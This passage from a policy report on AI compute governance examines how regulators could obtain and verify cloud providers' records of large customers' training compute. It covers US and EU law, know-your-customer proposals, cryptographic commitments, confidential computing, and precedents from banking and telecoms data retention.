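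American law can require a provider to disclose data even when doing so would break foreign law. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* describes how Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Act covers data stored abroad. It also created a procedure for challenging demands that would break foreign law, but this procedure applies only to the contents of communications and only to countries with a suitable agreement with the United States. A provider that objects to handing over European usage records would therefore have to rely on more general principles of respect for foreign law.

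Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country directly order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. For any criminal offence, a prosecutor can request subscriber data, which includes identity, payment details, and the type and duration of the service. Requests for traffic data and content generally require a judge's approval and an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

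The regulation covers services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of what they offer. An ordinary cloud service qualifies, but a provider that rents out bare machines might argue that its service does not. More importantly, the regulation applies only to criminal proceedings. The European Commission could not use it to check a developer's training compute under the AI Act, because the Act's penalties are administrative fines. American and European civil regulators therefore lack the strongest tools for obtaining these records.

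### Trade secrets

A developer's computing use can be a trade secret if it has commercial value because it is not generally known and the developer takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The size of a new cluster or the start date of a large training run might qualify. The monthly price of Anthropic's SpaceX contract would not, because SpaceX has published it.

Trade-secret law mostly limits what an authority does with information after receiving it. EU law on trade secrets allows disclosures that other laws require. In the United States, federal employees commit a crime if they reveal confidential business information without legal authority, and agencies can withhold it from people who request government documents. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality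 and then discloses them. An agency that received usage reports would therefore have to protect them, particularly from the developers' competitors, which include the cloud companies.

### A quarterly list of large customers

Suppose a US agency asks an American cloud company for a list, every quarter, of all customers with access to at least 3,800 H100s or equivalent chips, roughly enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The company has 50 such customers, ten of them European. The agency wants the following information about each:

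| Information | US law today | Main EU concern for the ten European customers |
|---|---|---|
| Company's name and address | A subpoena normally reaches it | Data Act, if the record is in the EU |
| Chip-hours by type | Needs consent, a court order or a warrant | Data Act, if the record is in the EU |
| Beneficial owners | Probably needs consent, a court order or a warrant | GDPR, where the owner is a person |
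| Account administrator's name and email | A subpoena reaches it | GDPR |
| Login times and IP addresses | A subpoena reaches them | GDPR, where they can identify someone |

The Stored Communications Act forbids the company from volunteering customer records to the agency. The agency might subpoena the names alone, but the company would have good grounds to object, because everyone on the list has at least 3,800 H100s and the names would therefore also reveal usage. The agency cannot get a court order either, because it is not conducting a criminal investigation of all 50 customers. It needs either the customers' consent or a new law from Congress.

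Such a law would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge if it covered only very large customers, required only figures the company already had, and allowed the company to contest a demand in court. *California Bankers* supports a reporting duty of this kind. The company would cite *Airbnb*, but the city in that case wanted details about individual hosts across a whole industry. Requiring login records would make the law harder to defend, because they add little to a count of chips and show employees' movements and habits.

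Congress cannot create a legal basis under the GDPR for the European customers' data. The company could avoid most of this problem by leaving out administrators, logins and individual owners, because the rest of the information is about companies and the GDPR mostly does not apply to it.

The Data Act may still apply, depending on where the company keeps its usage records. If it holds them only in Virginia, the restriction on foreign access does not cover them because they are not "held in the Union". If it holds them in Frankfurt and disclosure would break a European law on trade secrets or confidentiality, the agency's demand would have difficulty meeting the Data Act's conditions, because a standing request for every large customer does not identify a suspect or an infringement. The company could then face a penalty in the EU for complying or in the United States for refusing, unless the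 two agreed on how to share the records.

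## What would a proportionate scheme collect, and would it be worth the cost?

A scheme for keeping and disclosing compute providers' records could cover a few dozen customers or millions. The number covered largely determines the scheme's cost, its effect on privacy and how many useless reports it produces. A narrow scheme would probably be worth its modest cost, but the experience of banks and telephone companies is much less encouraging for a broad one.

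### Which customers and which records

A size cut-off needs a time limit. If a rule counted every operation a customer ever performed, a company running 1,000 H100s continuously would pass 10²⁵ operations in under a year, although its cluster is far too small for frontier training. A cut-off of 10²⁵ operations in any 90 days would leave that company out. It would cover customers running about 3,800 H100s or more at 34% utilisation, who would spend at least $83 million a year at $2.50 per chip-hour.

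The 2024 US proposal would cover only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover American customers too, because American companies' models can also pose risks. A scheme should also cover companies' own AI teams. Otherwise it would miss about half of frontier computing power and give developers a reason to buy chips instead of renting them.

The list of records can be short. To find out who is behind an account, a regulator needs the customer's legal name and the identities of its ultimate parent, its main owners and anyone else who pays the bill. To calculate the maximum amount of computing the customer could have done, it needs the type and number of chips, the rental dates, and which machines could exchange data with one another. A sentence on the purpose of the rental gives an investigator a stated use to check later.

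Records this simple are cheap to store for years. For the start-up that rented 1,250 servers for 90 days, an allocation log with one row per server per day would have 112,500 rows and fit easily on a phone. Telemetry takes far more space, so a provider could keep hourly averages instead of the full data. Five years would be a reasonable minimum for the log, since Google already keeps its payment records that long.

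### Who holds the records and when they are disclosed

The three main ways to organise the records would treat a developer quite differently if it trained one model across three providers, with 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each.

| | Provider keeps records and answers lawful requests | Provider reports large customers | Independent auditor compares providers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the records | Nobody, until an authority asks | The regulator | The auditor, who reports the result |
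| What leads to disclosure | An investigation | Crossing a threshold | A regular audit or a developer's declaration |
| The developer with three providers | Escapes notice unless somebody already suspects it | Escapes a 10²⁶ threshold, but not one of 10²⁵ | Comes to light if the auditor knows about all three |
| Main weakness | US civil regulators can obtain few usage records | The regulator builds up a store of trade secrets | The developer may hide a provider |

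Keeping records without reporting them is the least intrusive arrangement, but it helps only after someone becomes suspicious. Reporting gives the regulator a list of large customers before anything goes wrong, though in the United States it would need the customers' consent or a new law. An auditor can examine the details without passing them all to the government.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how auditors could examine chip exporters' checks on their customers. An accredited auditor would produce a report on each customer's identity, owners, sites and intended use, in a standard, machine-readable format. Software at the Bureau of Industry and Security would compare these reports with licences and shipping records and flag any customer whose report was missing. Officials would then read the high-risk cases. The paper rates these audits as moderately effective,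 and gives the same rating to audits of the computing power that clouds supply. The United States does not yet have an accreditation system for such auditors.

Auditors also have to guard against staged evidence. The same paper describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Auditors are harder to deceive when they compare two companies' records than when they visit a site, because the deceiver has to falsify both sets of records.

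The arrangements can also be combined. Providers could report only the names of customers above 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and an auditor could examine the detailed records of those whose compliance with a legal duty needed checking. The regulator could then identify the developer with three providers without receiving every invoice.

### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim developed the reporting model in the most detail. They wanted the US government to set a threshold in total operations, initially at about the level used to train the largest models of 2023. They cite an estimate that one of these, GPT-4, cost $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms could justify lowering it and better safeguards could justify raising it.

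A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity checks. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a customer using 40,000 H100s at 34% utilisation would trigger the warnings on about days 43 and 69 and reach the threshold on day 86. The provider would have 17 days after the second warning to finish its checks, which is not long if it has to trace an offshore holding company. Egan and Heim expect most checks to happen earlier, because customers on this scale have to negotiate for scarce chips in advance.

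The checks would resemble those at a bank. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, the articles of association, a tax number, and lists of directors and senior managers. For key staff and all beneficial owners, it would record names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. It would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and investigate anyone the customer sublet it to.

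After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as a larger contract or usage that looked like training when the customer had declared something else. It would report customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for much more computing power than the leading models had needed. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks, substantial penalties and the power to order a provider to stop serving a customer. They say the government could consider rewarding whistleblowers.

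The scheme's great advantage is that it starts from records providers already have and doesn't require them to look at code or data. It has several weaknesses:

- The threshold has no time limit. Egan and Heim expected customers to be either far below it or well above it, but a steady medium-sized customer would eventually cross it.
- A provider can't easily verify what a customer says about its purpose, as Egan and Heim acknowledge.
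- Most of the high-risk signs concern foreign adversaries. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the main sign that could apply is an unusually large request, which might equally describe an ambitious newcomer.
- The personal details are excessive for a well-known company. A director's home address says nothing about a training run.
- The proposal doesn't say how long providers should keep the records.

Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule would support such a scheme by making shell companies easier to uncover. The rule, which took effect in January 2024, required companies to tell the Treasury who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule now offers less support.

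*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, for the more general objection that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with other rules, such as those on privacy. This objection is much weaker against a scheme that only records how many chips a few dozen companies rent.

### The "Pause Button"

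In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a far more demanding scheme, a worldwide system that could stop any training run above an agreed limit. They think records and tests of finished models come too late if a model could cause irreversible harm once it exists. One of them works at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

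Cloud providers would verify the identity of every customer above a threshold, document its project and confirm that it complied with safety rules. They would log all of the customer's access and usage under that identity, report suspicious activity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone who had not passed the checks. Inspectors would examine the providers' logs and the configuration of their systems. Penalties could rise from fines to criminal prosecution.

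The cloud rules are one part of the plan. An international registry would track chips from the factory to their current owner, and governments would limit how many chips companies could make and export. Under "offline licensing", each licence would let a chip perform a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained a new licence. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 34 days at 34% utilisation. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that a version using software built into existing chips could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Stronger versions need new secure hardware, which would take several years to develop.

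They acknowledge the plan's difficulties. Developers could split a large job into pieces below the limit, and newer training methods make limits on cluster size less effective. The plan also depends on political will and international cooperation that do not yet exist. A major country that did not join could attract the training that other countries had banned.

The limit also has to fall as algorithms become more efficient if it is to keep blocking the same capabilities, and Anthropic has already trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Each reduction would extend the scheme to more universities and ordinary businesses. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit with the help of capability tests. Those experts would have great power over who could do AI research, and a mistaken refusal could idle a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

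The case for the Pause Button therefore depends on how likely a single training run is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks this is a serious near-term danger may accept all these drawbacks, because a record of the run would not prevent the catastrophe. A much smaller scheme would provide most of the benefit for someone who mainly wants developers to report honestly. Both could start with voluntary identity checks, which Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest providers could pilot.

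### Disclosing less

The simplest protection is to report only totals that cover enough companies to hide any one of them. Providers could also report a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, instead of an exact figure.

A scheme can separate identity from usage by giving each customer a code. The regulator would receive usage figures under the codes, while another party held the list of names and released a name only when that customer crossed a threshold. This would protect medium-sized customers fairly well but do little for the largest developers, because anyone who follows the industry could guess, for example, who was renting 220,000 GPUs near Memphis.

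#### Commitments to a record

A provider can also keep a log private and still let a regulator check later that it hasn't been altered. At the end of each day, the provider adds a long random number to the log and calculates a hash, a kind of fingerprint of the data. It sends only the hash to the regulator. If an investigation begins a year later, the provider hands over the log and the random number, and the regulator recalculates the hash. A match shows that the log is the one that existed on that day. The random number prevents the regulator from working out the log's contents early by testing guesses against the hash.

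Hashing the logs is cheap, and software companies already use similar methods to detect tampering. But a hash can't show that a log was accurate when the provider made it. It also can't restore a deleted log, so a scheme would still need a minimum retention period.

A Pedersen commitment, a technique from 1991, lets a regulator check a total without seeing the amounts behind it. Each provider takes the customer's number of operations, *x*, and a secret random number, *r*, and publishes:

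C = gˣ × hʳ

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers in a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover *x* from C. Multiplying the commitments adds the hidden amounts:

C₁ × C₂ × C₃ = g^(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) × h^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

For the developer with 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of three providers, the regulator would multiply the three commitments. The developer would then reveal the total, 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the sum of the random numbers, and the regulator could confirm that they matched the product. It would not learn how much the developer had bought from each provider. The method still depends on the regulator knowing about all three providers.

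### Proving one fact about a job

Confidential computing might let a developer prove one fact that its bills can't show, such as which data it used, while keeping everything else secret. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains how this works on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips.

The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with keys that the provider's software never receives. The GPUs start in a protected mode, and the system encrypts data moving between them and the processor. The hardware then signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, a process called attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what is running before trusting it.

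Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The check could work as follows:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a small program that counts operations, and both inspect it.
2. The developer runs the program alongside its training code inside the protected environment.
3. The hardware signs a statement that the agreed program is running, and the regulator checks the signature.
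4. When training ends, the program releases one signed answer, such as "below 10²⁶".

The regulator does not see the code or the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers could use the same approach to show that they ran a particular evaluation or did not train on a certain dataset. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a limited, open-source version of such hardware-backed certificates already exists.

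The main recent advance is in speed. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the lack of support for several GPUs as the central limitation. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one eight-GPU server. With protection on, well-configured inference was about 1–3% slower. Training was about 10–13% slower with 16-bit numbers, and one training test with 8-bit numbers took 24% longer. They did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

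They also did not measure training across several servers, where the slowdown could be larger. Protected mode blocks the usual direct route between a GPU and the network, so data must take a slower path through the processor's memory. If the slowdown were only 10–13%, the start-up that spent $54 million on 10,000 H100s would pay roughly $5–7 million in extra rental. That is expensive for a check on one number, though a developer might already want the protection for its model weights.

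Attestation has gaps too. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer can't yet verify the software that controls the connections between GPUs on a shared Blackwell system. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from protected processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Such an attack is especially worrying when a developer owns the data centre, because the developer could use it to forge the evidence the regulator relies on.

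Confidential computing also reduces what a provider can observe. Nvidia disables detailed profiling in this mode to stop the profiler from leaking protected data. The provider's allocation log, bills and power readings are unaffected.

#### Proofs that don't require trust in a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of training, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to the weights, and can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Fine-tuning is the easiest place to start because a developer can leave a large model unchanged and prove only the changes to a small addition.

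The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which would let a developer answer an auditor's later questions without revealing its dataset or weights. The developer cryptographically commits to both and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. The auditor can then request the result of a chosen calculation on them.

These methods are not ready for frontier models. *Training Witnesses* (2026) notes that several existing certificates of training work only for tiny models, and *OVIG* (2026) finds current proof systems too costly and hard to deploy for routine large-scale training. Cheaper methods check less of the training. In one, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model so that an auditor can repeat a few selected steps.

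| Technique | What works by late 2026 | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and coded identities | Statistical agencies use them routinely | Hiding the identity of the largest developers |
| Commitments to logs | The cryptography is mature | Use by cloud companies for AI oversight |
| Confidential computing | Training on eight GPUs, about 10–13% slower | Training on thousands of GPUs, and resistance to physical attacks |
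| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Small models and some fine-tuning | Frontier training |
| Chips that issue "receipts" for their operations | A design | Working hardware |

The last row refers to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A secure processor beside each chip would attach a count of operations to every intermediate result, and adding up the counts would give the total behind a finished model. This would show which operations belonged to which model, which no cloud bill can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) predicts that companies could meet an attestation requirement for running finished models within two or three years by adapting existing systems.

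A regulator could start using commitments and simple reports now, but it should not design a law around the other techniques until someone has demonstrated them on a large cluster.

### What banks have learned

US law requires banks to verify customers' identities as far as is reasonable and practicable, keep the information they used and check names against lists of suspected terrorists. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, proposes in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) to extend them to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. Banks must also report large cash transactions and file a suspicious-activity report when they think a customer may be breaking the law.

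In the 2023 financial year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports. Its 2024 budget provided for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim. If they had all only read suspicious-activity reports, each would have had about 13,000 to read a year.

Few individual suspicious-activity reports seem to prompt action by law enforcement. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. The institute has an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and the figure leaves out cases in which investigators read a report without contacting the bank.

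Investigators give a more favourable picture. In a 2020 study of bank reporting, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because a searchable database can be valuable even if most of its entries never matter. Neither study shows how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the reports.

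Identity checks also depend on the people who carry them out. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for clients, contacting more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to identify the real owner. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. A secretive AI developer would need only one careless firm to hide who owns it, so a provider should investigate very large customers itself instead of relying on their company papers.

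Enforcement made a clear difference at banks. Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more customers splitting their transactions. Penalties have since grown, and in 2024 FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion.

The system is expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022. The Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that direct compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

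### What telephone records add

Telecoms data retention is the closest precedent for requiring companies to keep records in case an investigator needs them. Germany offers a rough natural experiment because its retention law took effect in 2008 and its constitutional court struck it down in March 2010. The law required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months.

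The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law studied the effects for the German justice ministry and published its findings in 2012. Its researchers compared the share of crimes that police solved before and after the ruling, compared Germany with Switzerland, which had kept its retention law, and interviewed police officers, prosecutors and judges. They found no evidence that losing the records had reduced the share of crimes solved, but some interviewees described investigations in which the missing data had mattered.

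This evidence is fairly weak, because retention lasted only about two years and many other things affect how many crimes police solve. If the records were decisive in one case in a thousand, national statistics would not show it. Still, the study suggests that a law covering everyone's records may produce benefits too small to measure.

According to member states' figures for 2008 in the European Commission's 2011 evaluation of data retention, about 70% of the records that authorities requested were no more than three months old, and about 90% were no more than six months old. AI oversight would probably need records to be kept for longer, because a regulator may not ask about a training run until after the model's release.

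### Where the comparison breaks down

A frontier scheme would begin with a few dozen companies, most of them already well known, whereas banks and telephone companies search for a few offenders among millions of ordinary people. If 50 customers each produced one report a quarter, the regulator would receive 200 a year, and two or three analysts could read them all. The scheme would also collect very little about private individuals.

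Some of the differences make AI oversight harder. Moving criminals' money through a bank is itself an offence, but renting 50,000 chips is not. Investigators have also learned to recognise money laundering from thousands of past cases, and nobody has a comparable record of undeclared frontier training runs. A provider asked to report "suspicious" computing would therefore mostly be guessing, though it could report much more confidently that a customer had 50,000 chips for 90 days.

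A small scheme would still be useful even if it never caught anyone, because a developer has less reason to understate its training compute if it knows an auditor will compare its declaration with three suppliers' invoices. This deterrent effect is plausible but would be hard to measure among so few companies.

### Cost and competition

The narrow scheme would cost little compared with what covered customers spend on compute. If thorough ownership checks and a yearly audit cost $200,000 per customer, that would be about 0.24% of the $83 million annual bill for the smallest covered customer, with 3,800 H100s.

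Fixed costs are a bigger concern for small providers, as they are for small banks. If a compliance programme costs $1 million a year, a cloud company with 50 large customers can spread the cost across them at $20,000 each. A company with one such customer would have to add the full $1 million, or 1.2%, to that customer's bill or accept a lower profit. Shared auditors and standard forms would help, because a small provider could buy the service instead of building its own department.

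Heim and colleagues expect a limited overall effect on competition, since the rules would apply only to providers with very large AI clusters and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. Who compares the records could matter more. If Amazon and Google exchanged details of Anthropic's usage, each would learn about a rival developer and about the other's cloud business. An independent auditor could do the comparison and tell the regulator only whether the developer's declaration was consistent with the records.
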